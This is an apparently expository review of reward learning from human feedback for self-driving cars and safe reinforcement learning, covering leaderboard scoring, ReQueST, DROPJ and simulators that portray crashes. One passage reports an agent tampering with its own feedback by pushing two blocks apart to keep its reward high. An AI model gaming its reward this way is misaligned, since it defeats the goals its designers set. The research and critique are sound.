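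$$\text{rating} \times 0.1^{\,e-1}.$$

A car that is 2.16 metres to the side of a path rated 10 has $e = 1.2$ and scores 6.3. The program takes the highest of the three scores at each time, averages these over the two times, and raises the result to 4 if it is lower.

This floor makes sense for paths that nobody rated, since three examples can't cover every acceptable path. But it also applies to paths that raters saw and gave 0. A planner that follows such a path into a collision scores 4, the same as one that takes a harmless route the raters hadn't considered. A crash therefore lowers the average score even less than on NAVSIM. A planner that scores 4 in scenes where it crashes and 9 in all others ranks above one with a steady 8.8, as long as it crashes in fewer than 4% of scenes.

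The permitted distance can also let a dangerous path score well. A path 1.5 metres closer to a cyclist than the one the raters approved may still count as a perfect match, and the formula includes no test for whether the car would hit the cyclist.

Scores on the public leaderboard are close together, with the six planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail ranging from 7.54 to 7.99. The best of them, Poutine, used the rater score as its reward in the last stage of training. AutoVLA, built on the same type of language model, used distance to the recorded path as its reward and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that training works better when the reward matches the test, although the two planners also learned from different data. Their own planner's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on rare situations, more cameras and repeated sampling. So the score rises with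 general improvements, but neither result shows how well it separates dangerous paths from merely awkward ones.

### Learning an aggressive style

Human feedback can also teach a planner how a particular driver likes to drive. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with TrajHF, a system that turns random noise into possible paths. To find situations where style matters, they studied moments when a human driver had taken over from the car, for instance because it was too cautious. They then collected 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, such as overtaking a slow vehicle in the opposite lane.

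For each recorded situation, TrajHF generates eight paths, and a program rewards each one for closeness to the aggressive driver's path. Half of the reward depends on the average distance between the two paths and half on the distance between their endpoints. Training then makes paths with above-average rewards more likely. Although the method's name refers to human feedback, people's comparisons of paths are used only to test the result. Five professional annotators compared paths in 199 situations without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the retrained planner's paths to match the requested style at least as well as the original's in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary supervised training on the same clips.

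The paper says TrajHF keeps its paths safe and feasible, but the reward has no term for collisions. One safeguard is an extra training loss meant to keep the planner close to its earlier behaviour. At the weight used in the main experiment, this loss seems to have had little effect, because the average distance from the aggressive paths was 1.124 with it and 1.130 without it. On ordinary drives, at least, the retrained planner came closer to the recorded human paths on average than before. The other safeguard is a filter that removes unsuitable paths from the set of candidates TrajHF generates while the car is driving.

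With this filter and 100 candidates per scene, TrajHF scored 94.0 on NAVSIM, close to the 94.8 that Shang and colleagues list for human drivers, and averaged 99.3 on NC. These are strong results for the generator and the filter, but they apparently don't test the aggressive style, because the planner in this experiment had not trained on the company's own driving data. Shang and colleagues object that TrajHF does not explicitly consider safety. Reporting the aggressive version's collisions on the same scenes would address that objection directly.

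Surmann and colleagues separate style from safety more fully. Their simulated car has a fixed core reward that covers collisions, leaving the road, and speeding, along with four style rewards whose weights a passenger can change. The passenger can ask for a faster or more comfortable ride without reducing the weight on collisions. Someone still has to set that weight high enough that a strong preference for speed can't outweigh it.

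### A safety term that danger switches on

A reward can also change with the situation, so that speed counts only when the road looks safe. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues at the University of Surrey (2025) applied this idea to recorded driving in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*. Recordings show what a car did but contain no rewards, so a learning algorithm can't distinguish good driving from bad. The researchers wrote a program that adds a reward to each step of a recording, and tested it at a pedestrian crossing where a parked van hides people until they walk out.

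The program first labels every part of the camera image as road, pavement, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. It then adds up three risks:

- A pedestrian on the road counts as a high risk, and one on the pavement as a low risk.
- A crossing partly hidden by traffic counts as a medium risk, and one in full view as a low risk.
- A pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and has disappeared counts as a medium risk.

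A formula converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and above 0.75 the program sets a danger switch $s$ to 1. Otherwise $s$ is 0. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$-s\left(\zeta\frac{v^2}{d} + \eta\,[\text{collision}]\right) + (1-s)\,\mu v - \xi\,(\Delta v)^2,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ its distance from the pedestrian, $\Delta v$ the change in speed over the step, and the Greek letters are positive weights. The bracket is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. While the switch is on, the car earns nothing for speed, and halving its speed at a given distance cuts the first penalty to a quarter. The penalty for jerky driving always applies. Danger therefore cancels the reward for progress but not the concern for comfort, and with badly chosen weights a car might still brake too gently.

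The collision penalty $\eta$ also depends on the switch $s$. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the other risks are low, the label for hitting the pedestrian can contain a reward for speed and no penalty. The simulator can detect collisions separately, so applying the penalty whenever it detects one, regardless of $s$, would fix this problem.

Asodia and colleagues used a program to label 22,101 simulated steps in half an hour, whereas a vision-language model needed about 60 hours. They trained three learning algorithms on the labels and report that each learned a meaningful policy. They also tried the program on 1,315 samples of real driving recorded by Audi, and compared its labels with those of one person who had marked where the car should yield or be careful. The labels differed moderately, and the program flagged some unsafe moments that the annotator had missed. With only one annotator,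 it is hard to tell how many of the other differences were false alarms. Ordinary recordings can rarely settle such disagreements because they contain hardly any collisions.

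## Feedback on simulated accidents

A reward model can't learn how people judge an event that none of its clips shows, and it would be unethical to injure a pedestrian to get the footage. Existing recordings help little. *RCG* (2025), which presents a method for generating dangerous traffic scenarios, notes that truly critical interactions are sparse or missing in ordinary driving data, while crash data sets are small and coarsely labelled. The dangerous moments that ordinary recordings do contain almost always ended safely, often because the driver reacted in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias.

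A learned simulator can get round the problem by showing people accidents that never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation.

### How ReQueST makes its clips

ReQueST starts with recordings of the environment, which in the original experiments came mostly from random exploration, and trains a simulator on them. It then searches for clips that are worth asking about. For a clip $\tau$, the search maximises

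$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ estimates how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the clip according to the simulator, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. Each round produces one clip for each of four versions of $J$.

| What the search maximises | Purpose | Resulting clip in a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between several copies of the reward model | Find labels that would change the model | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
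| Predicted reward | Expose bad behaviour that the model scores highly | Drives along the road and takes a bend |
| The negative of predicted reward | Collect examples of danger | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Difference from earlier clips | Cover new behaviour | Stands still |

The user doesn't compare these clips but labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model learns to predict the labels, and the reward for a step is

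$$r = p_{\text{good}} R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{neutral}} R_{\text{neutral}} + p_{\text{unsafe}} R_{\text{unsafe}},$$

where each $p$ is a predicted probability and each $R$ a constant. After refitting the model, ReQueST makes new clips, and this continues until the user is satisfied with what the clips reveal about the model. The agent (the car or other machine that the method controls) then acts by planning through the simulator.

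The user labels what is unsafe, but a programmer decides how bad it is by choosing the reward constants. Reddy and colleagues set $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ to −10 and $R_{\text{good}}$ to 1 in a navigation task. In the racing game they chose −1 and 10, so that the car wouldn't be too cautious. With those values, a step that the model considers 80% likely to be unsafe and 20% likely to be good still gets a reward of 1.2.

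In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position. Two other methods, which used feedback only on behaviour from the training environment, detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

We can learn little from this result about learned simulators, because Reddy and colleagues programmed the rules of movement themselves. Each clip was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, with $\lambda = 0$, so ReQueST could get feedback on the trap without finding a path to it. The researchers describe the set-up as a sanity check. When they tested the agents from the starting point used in training instead, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

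The racing game is better evidence because its simulator had learned from images. Leaving out the clips with the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, probably because examples of driving off the road were otherwise rare. But the clips had to follow the simulator's predictions closely, because with more freedom the search produced videos that made no sense to a viewer. The search also takes a lot of computing, which is one reason Kazantzidis and colleagues compared ReQueST with clips made by a human player.

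### Collecting apples beside a cliff

A program supplied all the labels in those earlier experiments. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Their agent moved through a three-dimensional arena, which it saw in the first person. Two apples lay in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In another, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks.

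Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas, with instructions to go everywhere and try everything without falling off or touching a block. The researchers trained the simulator on the resulting 15,000 recordings. Contractors then spent another 10 hours rating short simulated clips by drawing a curve under each video, with a value between −1 and 1 for every frame. They were supposed to raise the curve as the agent approached an apple and drop it to the minimum whenever the agent came too close to the edge or a block. The first 500 clips showed random movement. For the next 200, the researchers searched for action sequences with the highest or lowest predicted reward.

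Beside the cliff, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell in about half of its runs. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors while exploring.

The standard agent earned 1 point per apple and lost only 1 point for a fall. Rahtz and colleagues also tried penalties of 5 and 10, but training no longer converged. A fall also ended the run, so the agent could not collect any more apples. Eating two apples and then falling still scored 1 point, compared with 0 for standing still. Knox and colleagues found the same weakness in driving rewards, probably for the same reason.

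A penalty that started small and grew might have made the baseline agent more careful, but Rahtz and colleagues report only fixed penalties, so the factor of 3 to 20 comes from a rather lenient comparison. A better baseline would probably have narrowed ReQueST's advantage without removing it, because any agent that learns about the edge by falling still has to fall sometimes.

ReQueST's own reward was not strict about falls either. The contractors' curves gave the most points for standing next to an apple, so an agent that followed them would never have eaten it. The researchers therefore added a 100-point bonus whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, a drop that should happen when an apple disappears. On the contractors' scale, the agent loses at most 1 point for each step at the edge. It planned 100 steps ahead and discounted rewards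 by 1% per step, so it would lose at most about 63 points by spending the whole plan there. The bonus for eating an apple within the first 40 steps was larger than that loss. The agent probably stayed safe because it could usually reach an apple without going near the edge.

The results with the red blocks fit this explanation. The blocks stood between the agent and the apples, and the ReQueST agent broke the safety rule more often than it did beside the cliff. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to the blocks being hard to avoid in the smaller arenas. The large bonus may also have contributed.

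The standard agent did far worse with the blocks. The researchers had made its reward depend on the distance between them so that they could study an agent that tampers with its own feedback. The agent pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the run, and ate hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, because its reward came from the model of the contractors' curves.

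Rare events were still a problem when the contractors gave simple labels instead of curves. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the version of ReQueST trained on good, neutral and unsafe labels ate barely one apple per run. A reward model for driving would have the same problem if accidents appeared in its clips only by chance.

### A simulator trained only on safe recordings

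Some of the contractors had fallen off the edge or touched a block, so the simulator's training data included a few accidents. To test whether these were necessary, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained one. They trained a new simulator on the rest, had contractors rate new clips from it, and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before, both beside the cliff and near the blocks.

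This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulator could portray a fall. It may not have needed to, because the contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. Safe recordings contain plenty of views of a nearby edge, and an agent that learns to keep its distance from the edge doesn't have to predict what happens beyond it.

Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies to some extent on such warning signs. Their counterexample is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a tiny change in grip can break the cup. They suggest recording a robot that drops plastic cups, hoping the simulator will generalize to porcelain.

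Driving falls between the cliff and the cup. Cars routinely pass within a metre of pedestrians, and the danger depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's direction. The reward model in the apple task scored one frame at a time, so it received no direct information about speed. A single frame of a car approaching a crossing could look the same whether the car is about to stop or drive on. A reward model for driving would need several frames at once, and its simulator would have to reproduce movement accurately as well as scenery.

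### Rating danger in a blurred video

The contractors in the DeepMind test rated only simulated clips, so the test did not compare ratings of simulated danger with ratings of real danger. Their instructions also left them little to judge, because they had to treat the edge as "all or nothing", drawing the curve at its minimum when the agent was too close and never below zero otherwise. This made the ratings more consistent, but the curves contain no information about how much worse a fall is than a near miss.

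Contractors were also told to draw 0, the same as for an agent facing a wall, if a video became too blurred to follow. This could hide danger, because a simulator is likely to blur where it has little experience, and after training on safe recordings, that includes accidents. A plan that leads into the blur would then score better than one that visibly approaches the edge. Giving blurred clips a low score or discarding them would have been safer, though a low score might also have kept the agent away from harmless places that the contractors hadn't explored.

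The simulator also put the red blocks in arbitrary places if they weren't in the first frame, so the researchers let the agent start only where it was likely to see them. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues found that the benefit of more recordings levelled off at around 100,000, and suspected that their network's design was the main limit.

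In principle, one could also run the finished agent in the simulator to check that it is safe before releasing it, but the simulators in this test weren't accurate enough and didn't stay coherent for a whole run. The researchers eventually chose the reward model's settings based on how well agents did in the arena itself. They admit that this wouldn't be possible in the real world. The count of training accidents excludes any falls in these trials, and presumably any in the standard agent's tuning runs.

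### Driving simulators that miss the crash

Video generation has improved a great deal since 2022, and blur is no longer the main concern. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two recent driving simulators, Vista and GEM, on dashcam recordings of 100 real accidents. Each simulator received one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car then took, and had to generate the rest of the video. When the frame came from half a second before the impact, Vista showed a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%.

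In the other scenes, they usually avoided the crash because the car didn't follow its intended path, for instance by stopping, or because the gap to the other vehicle never closed. Sometimes the other driver swerved or sped away. In one scene, Vista made a van disappear from the road.

Such errors would be worse for ReQueST than blur, because a rater can see that a clip is blurred but can't tell that a convincing one should have ended differently. Suppose the search for a dangerous clip picks a path that leads straight into a pedestrian, but the simulator shows the car stopping in time. A rater would reasonably approve of the clip, and a reward model that takes the chosen actions into account would then learn that driving at the pedestrian is acceptable.

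The researchers then trained their own simulator on about equal amounts of ordinary driving and dashcam footage from an accident collection, including 6,194 crash clips. They gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that contain other road users. Half a second before impact, their simulator showed the collision in 86% of the scenes. The test accidents came from the same collection as the training accidents (though not from the same videos), which probably helped. But the simulator showed a collision in only 8% of 50 accident-free clips from the collection, so it hadn't simply learned to produce a crash whenever it saw that kind of footage.

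There is some evidence that a driving simulator has to be trained on footage of accidents before it can portray them reliably. Dashcams have already recorded thousands, so nobody needs to stage any.

A few false collisions do no harm when people are giving feedback, since a rater can judge a crash whether or not it would really have happened. They matter more when a car uses the simulator to plan. On ordinary city driving, the new simulator showed a false collision in at most 1% of clips. If one moment in 10,000 really leads to a crash and the false alarm rate is 1%, fewer than one in a hundred predicted collisions would be real. A car that braked for all of them would be unbearable to ride in and sometimes dangerous to the traffic behind it.

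The researchers also tested planning with a van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. A person drove the van in six trials, and the researchers used each simulator to choose between driving on and braking at 60 recorded moments. Once the dummy had started to cross, planning with the new simulator resulted in a choice to brake every time, compared with 30% for Vista. Before that, it resulted in unnecessary choices to brake in three of 30 cases, each just before the dummy moved. The new simulator was too slow to drive the van, taking 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video. The researchers scored the options with a hand-written formula like NAVSIM's, so the experiment tested planning with simulated accidents but not learning from people's judgements of them.

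Other developers have added accidents from different sources. *ReSim* (2025) combines recordings of real driving with hazardous manoeuvres from a conventional simulator, which can produce as many crashes as needed. It also includes a model that estimates a reward from the generated video, but leaves open how to train a driving policy inside the simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also uses conventional simulators, and notes that their physics is good but they cover a limited range of traffic scenarios. Xiaomi therefore adds videos from a general video generator, after people have removed poor or inconsistent ones. These reviewers would notice if a van disappeared, but would probably miss a car stopping two metres too early.

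Waymo (2026) relies on broad training data instead. Its simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo presents examples but no measurements of accuracy. Realistic examples don't establish accuracy, since Vista's videos also looked plausible while leaving out most of the collisions.

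*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) takes a generator trained on ordinary traffic and steers it towards crashes using a small library of real ones. This produced more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. These could be used in questions for raters, although the project's aim was to test self-driving cars.

Training on generated dangerous scenes can improve a planner even without human feedback. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generated scenes that targeted a particular planner's weaknesses and then trained the planner on them. In a simulated collision test, this lowered the collision rate of the planner SparseDrive from 28.0% to 12.2% and that of DiffusionDrive from 37.5% to 19.2%. When DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive,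 its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 when it trained on scenes made for it. If the same is true of clips used for human feedback, simulated accidents made for one planner will miss many of the mistakes another makes.

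## Asking people for the reason behind a preference

When people reject a simulated accident, an ordinary preference label doesn't record why. Kazantzidis and colleagues developed DROPJ (the J stands for "justifications"), a method in which labellers also say whether each clip is safe. A preference based on safety then gets a stronger label than a preference for any other reason.

In *How to Train Your Agent*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) had already asked people for reasons while the agent was learning. A person compared two possible actions and added a warning if at least one was unsafe, and these answers were used to train the policy directly. DROPJ applies the idea to recorded clips and uses the answers to fit a reward model.

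### From recordings to a driving car

The main experiments use a car-racing game seen from above, in which driving on the grass or the kerb counts as unsafe. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers played the game 600 times, mostly safely but sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and trained a learned simulator on the recordings.
2. A person drove in the simulator with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each. This driver explored freely and visited unsafe places deliberately.
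3. A program drew random pairs of 20-step clips from these ten drives. A labeller said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. The reward model learned from the answers.
4. The car drove in the real game by planning. Every four steps, the planner tried 15 action sequences in the simulator, each 15 steps long, and started on the one with the highest predicted return.

The labeller's answers become preference labels as follows.

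| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Better clip | Preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | First, without asking | 1 |
| No | Yes | Second, without asking | 0 |
| No | No | Neither, without asking | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe the training as completely safe because the learning car never leaves the simulator. But someone has to make the recordings for the first step, including some of failures. For real machines, the researchers suggest using recordings of past accidents or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

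The second step solves the shortage of unsafe clips. In a set of 600 comparisons, at least one of two labellers answered 428, and 325 of those included an unsafe clip.

### The return gaps behind the labels

A soft label changes the return gap that the reward model tries to reach. Let $\Delta$ be the return of the first clip minus that of the second, and $P$ the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first. For a label $\mu$, the cross-entropy loss changes with $\Delta$ at the rate

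$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\Delta} = P - \mu.$$

The loss is therefore lowest when $P = \mu$, which under the Bradley–Terry model means

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

| Preference label | Return gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 ($\ln 3$) |
| 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 0.98 | 3.9 |
| 1 | no finite value |

With a label of 0.75, training moves the difference between the two returns toward 1.1 points. With a label of 1, training keeps increasing the difference, but more weakly as it grows.

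An ordinary preference method also records a label of 1 for every clear choice. DROPJ keeps the safety labels at that strength and weakens all the others, which keeps the returns of safe clips close together. Even if a labeller compares every pair among very many safe clips and ranks them consistently, labels of 0.75 put the best and the worst only about 2.4 points apart. An unsafe clip therefore only has to fall about 2.4 points below the best safe clip to rank below all of them.

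This also lowers the risk that a policy trained on the reward would take, but not by nearly enough. Suppose training stops when the collision clip from the pedestrian example is 10 points below clip B, in which the car brakes. Labellers have also compared B with a smooth drive that hits nobody, and preferred the smooth one. With a label of 0.75, the smooth drive is 1.1 points above B, so driving smoothly has the higher expected return whenever the risk of a collision is below

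$$\frac{1.1}{1.1 + 10} \approx 10\%.$$

If both preferences had a label of 1 and both gaps had grown to 10 points, the limit would be 50%. For the limit to be one in a million, the collision would have to be about 1.1 million points below B. No practical label can express such a gap, since even a gap of 20 points corresponds to a label of 0.999999998.

The planner in DROPJ avoids one difficulty with small penalties because a penalty that outweighs everything else in a 20-step clip also does so in a 15-step plan. But the planner simulates each action sequence only once. A collision that happens one time in a thousand would almost never appear in the simulation, so no penalty for the collision itself could prevent it. To prevent it, the reward model would also have to give low scores to the moments that lead up to a collision.

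### The limits of the safety theorem

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other aims. Their proof compares how strongly different labels influence training. When the model's predicted probability is $P = 0.5$, a label of 1 has an influence of 0.5 and a label of 0.75 has an influence of 0.25. Answers about safety, which get the label of 1, therefore affect the model more.

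That is correct as far as it goes, but it describes the start of training. It doesn't guarantee that every safe clip will end up above every unsafe one. Suppose the reward model can't detect a certain danger and distinguishes clips only by speed. In every safe pair, the labeller prefers the faster clip, and in every pair with a danger, the faster clip is the unsafe one. If the difference in speed is always the same, the model ends up favouring the faster clip with probability

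$$P = \frac{0.75\,n}{n + m},$$

where $n$ is the number of safe pairs and $m$ the number of pairs with a danger. This is above one half whenever $n$ is more than twice $m$. The model then gives unsafe clips the higher return in every pair with a danger. If all the labels were 1, it would do so as soon as $n$ exceeded $m$.

In this example, recording the reason has the same effect as counting each comparison about safety twice. That helps when dangerous clips are common, as they were in the racing game. If only one comparison in a thousand involved danger, doubling its weight would hardly matter. Asking for reasons therefore can't replace the second step of the method, in which a person produces the dangerous clips.

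### When both clips are unsafe

A pair of unsafe clips gets a label of 0.5, so training pushes their returns together. A car that touches the grass with one wheel and a car that drives deep into it count as equally bad. On a real road, hitting a bollard would count the same as hitting a pedestrian, and hitting a pedestrian at 10 km/h would count the same as hitting one at 50 km/h. Because the reward model adds up scores for single steps, a clip with more unsafe steps will tend to have a lower return, but training on the 0.5 labels counteracts this.

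The researchers noticed the problem in pairs where one clip shows the car returning from the grass to the road and the other shows it leaving the road. Both clips are unsafe, so the rule would rate them equal. They told labellers to skip such pairs because an equal rating could mislead the reward model. Labellers also skipped pairs comparing a car returning to the road with a car staying on the grass. These instructions avoid wrong labels, but they leave the model without direct evidence that a car on the grass should return to the road.

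Asking people which of two unsafe clips is worse would fill this gap. The question would be most useful when a crash is unavoidable, because the planner then has only unsafe options.

### Less driving on grass, at some cost

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with two versions that didn't ask for reasons. The labeller had to choose a clip in one version and could also call the clips equal in the other. Each version used 500 comparisons, and the researchers tested the best model from each on ten drives. With DROPJ, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with either the forced choice ($p = 0.0036$) or the version that allowed ties ($p = 0.0215$). It slowed down before bends, while the others often didn't and sometimes spun off the road.

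DROPJ's return on the game's own scale, which the researchers used only for evaluation, was significantly lower than that of the version that allowed ties ($p = 0.0058$). It did not differ significantly from that of the forced-choice version ($p = 0.16$). Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using ordinary preferences for a race and DROPJ for a city centre, which is sensible given these results.

The $p$-values measure variation between ten drives with one selected model per method, not how much the result would vary if the researchers collected new answers and trained again. They did this once for DROPJ, using a second labeller's answers. The car then stayed off the grass completely and averaged a return of 2,086. A conventional learner that could see the true reward reached about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

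The soft labels appear to have caused the improvement. When the researchers gave every preference a label of 1, DROPJ became effectively the same as the version that allowed ties, because the safety answers no longer changed anything. They also trained models with many other pairs of weights and found that, for any given weight on ordinary preferences, the car drove on the grass less as the weight on safety rose towards 1. When they lowered the ordinary weight from 0.75 to 0.6, the car spent slightly more time on the grass, probably because it was driving worse in general.

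Giving reasons took the labeller little extra time. A comparison took 7.9 seconds on average with DROPJ, 7.4 with ties allowed and 7.1 with a forced choice. All 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes with DROPJ, seven more than with the forced choice. However, the benefit of giving reasons only appeared after about 300 comparisons.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also compared their approach with ReQueST, which searches the simulator for informative clips and collects a label for each step. The search took more than three minutes per clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for ReQueST's best model, compared with five minutes of human driving. To test the effect of the clip source separately, the researchers kept ReQueST's labels but used clips from the human driver. These clips were more varied, and the return was higher, though with weak statistical support ($p = 0.06$), while time on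 the grass didn't change.

DROPJ beat this hybrid on both measures, with $p = 0.0002$ for the return and $p = 0.015$ for the grass. The grass result is weaker evidence about preferences than it seems, because the hybrid kept ReQueST's reward of 10 for good steps and −1 for unsafe ones, which gave it little incentive to keep off the grass. A larger penalty would have made the comparison fairer.

The researchers also changed the game after training. On a road so narrow that the car barely fitted, DROPJ still tried to stay off the grass, and in very sharp bends it sometimes stopped altogether. It coped when either the road or the grass had a new colour, but drove much worse when both did, probably because the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green.

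A yes-or-no answer about safety doesn't identify what made the clip unsafe, so it can't prevent this. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use the stated reason to guide the reward model towards what the person meant and away from accidental features. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when conditions differ from those in training.

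### Potholes and other cars

When there are several hazards, each needs a weight. Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes, which slow the car down, and slow-moving cars, which it can hit. The labeller now names the most severe hazard in either clip and then picks the better clip. The label depends only on that hazard's weight. For example, if the car drives over grass and hits another car in one clip, and the other clip is safe, the label depends on the weight for car crashes and the grass has no effect.

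This rule keeps questions short, at about nine seconds each, but it loses information. A crash on its own gets the same label as a crash after a long drive across the grass. The labeller also can't indicate that one crash was worse than another.

The only hazards in the first test were potholes and grass. With a weight of 1 for both hazards and 0.75 for other reasons, the car avoided both better than when every weight was 1. It also covered more of the track, partly because it got stuck in potholes less often. When the researchers lowered the pothole weight to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When they lowered the grass weight instead, it stayed well away from potholes, even if that meant driving on the grass.

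Lowering a weight from 1 to 0.95 replaces an unlimited gap with one of 2.9 points, while lowering it from 0.95 to 0.75 reduces the gap by only another 1.8. This is why a change of 0.05 has such a clear effect here. Somebody who adjusts the weights without knowing this could easily regard 0.98 as almost the same as 1.

Once other cars were on the track, lowering the weight for one hazard also made the other more frequent. Lowering the weight for car crashes to 0.98 led to more crashes, as expected, but also to slightly more potholes, because a collision often pushed the car into one. Lowering the pothole weight led to a few more crashes, because other cars ran into the car when it had slowed down in a pothole. The researchers call this the carry-over effect and advise setting the weights with care when hazards are connected. Hazards on real roads usually are connected; for example, a driver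 who swerves to avoid one car may hit another.

Giving preferences based on other reasons a weight of 0.75 was also no longer clearly better than giving them a weight of 1. It led to fewer car crashes but more potholes and more driving on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that labellers had preferred clips in which the car wasn't heading towards an obstacle, even if neither clip showed a collision. These answers were about safety but counted as ordinary preferences, so reducing the weight of ordinary preferences also weakened useful safety feedback.

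For the remaining tests, the researchers therefore gave ordinary preferences a weight of 1. A preference for the faster of two safe clips then had no limit on its return gap, while a preference for avoiding a crash had a limit of 3.9 points, because potholes and cars had a weight of 0.98. The theorem requires the opposite order. These tests show that the weights can shift a car's behaviour from one hazard to another, but they don't show that safety comes first.

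### Wrong and disputed answers

Labels of 0.75 limit the damage from careless answers about style. A mistake changes the label from 0.75 to 0.25, which is half the change it would cause if clear preferences were labelled 1 or 0. To test this, Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers to comparisons in which both clips were safe. The two versions without reasons performed much worse. With DROPJ, the return fell less and the car still spent hardly any time on the grass.

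Mistakes about safety did far more harm. DROPJ withstood wrong answers in up to about 10% of the comparisons with an unsafe clip, but by 15% its driving had broken down too. The formula for the return gap suggests why. If 15% of the safety labels are 0 instead of 1, training has the same effect as using their average, 0.85, as a soft label. The return gap, which had no limit when every safety label was 1, shrinks to 1.7 points, not much more than the 1.1 points for an ordinary preference. If 25% of the labels were wrong, the two gaps would be equal.

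Real labellers made far fewer mistakes than that, at least in this game. The results below come from two people who answered the same 600 comparisons.

| | At least one clip unsafe | Both clips safe |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 287 | 75 |
| Different answers | 6 | 22 |
| Only one labeller skipped | 32 | 6 |

Both skipped the remaining 172. Among the comparisons neither skipped, they disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. So people seem to agree much more about safety than about style, which supports giving safety the stronger label.

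But the 2% figure depends on the option to skip. The labellers skipped comparisons when the simulated video was faulty, but also when a case was debatable, such as a car that veered slightly towards the grass and quickly corrected. If the 32 comparisons that only one of them skipped also count as differences, the rate is 12%. Many of these cases lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where labels are most useful to a reward model. The second labeller treated most of them as safe, and the car trained on those answers drove near the edge of the road slightly more often.

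The researchers propose an automatic check for mistakes. Several reward models, trained on answers known to be correct, predict each new answer. The labeller has to review the answer if it clearly differs from the prediction or if the models' predictions conflict. In a preliminary test, this check caught obvious mistakes. It would also flag a correct answer about a danger missing from the models' training data, so the labeller should be free to keep the original answer.

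### Safety learned from a crowd

Most existing databases contain comparisons without reasons. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to infer what people consider unsafe from such comparisons by looking for preferences shared by many people with different goals. For example, one person may prefer fast driving and another slow driving, but both reject a collision.

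They assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of $-K$ for every unsafe step. If clips have $L$ steps and the personal part is never larger than $r_{\max}$ in either direction, they prove that everybody prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one when

$$K > 2\,L\,r_{\max}.$$

For the 100-step clips in the pedestrian example, with at most 0.1 points for comfort per step, this means a penalty above 20. A penalty above 10 was enough there because comfort was never negative. With unlimited data, a single reward model fitted to everyone's answers would then rank all safe clips above all unsafe ones.

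Such a model also learns the crowd's personal tastes, so adding it to the reward for a new task can cause problems. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons (the required share is always more than half), the model ranks all clips as that group does. If most people in the database like to drive slowly, a preference unrelated to safety would then slow down a car that has to hurry.

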